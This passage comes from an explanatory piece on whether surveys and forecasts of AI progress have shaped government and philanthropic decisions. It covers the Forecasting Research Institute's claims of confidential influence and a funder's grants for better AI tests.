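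Any effect of the surveys on decisions would be easiest to see after January 2024, when the published median forecast moved 13 years earlier. Two editions of the British scenarios, three international safety reports and the UN panel's report have come out since, and none of them cites that change as a reason for anything. In 2025, American lawmakers ordered the Pentagon to start planning for AGI, but the summaries of the law don't mention a survey, and that year's hearings concentrated on dates given by companies and on measured trends. The surveys could still have influenced someone through a private briefing, since staff don't record everything they read.

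The Forecasting Research Institute says that most of its own influence works this way. Its chief executive says it has advised senior US national security officials and informed research at American and British government agencies, but that confidentiality prevents it from giving details. It has also given presentations to the Congressional Budget Office and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. He was answering a critic who doubted that forecasting deserved its funding, so he had a reason to emphasise the institute's successes, and outsiders can't check the confidential ones. He also said that government reports can't easily cite forecasting platforms, because the forecasters aren't the kind of experts policymakers usually rely on. That would help explain why official documents have cited researcher surveys more often than Metaculus.

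The institute's clearest public example of a changed decision involves a charitable funder. Participants in a forecasting tournament that the institute ran predicted that AI systems would reach the top scores on most existing tests within a few years. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, later offered grants for better tests and cited the tournament in its announcement. The institute says the funder told it that the tournament had played a role. The funder could act on this forecast without deciding when human-level AI would arrive.
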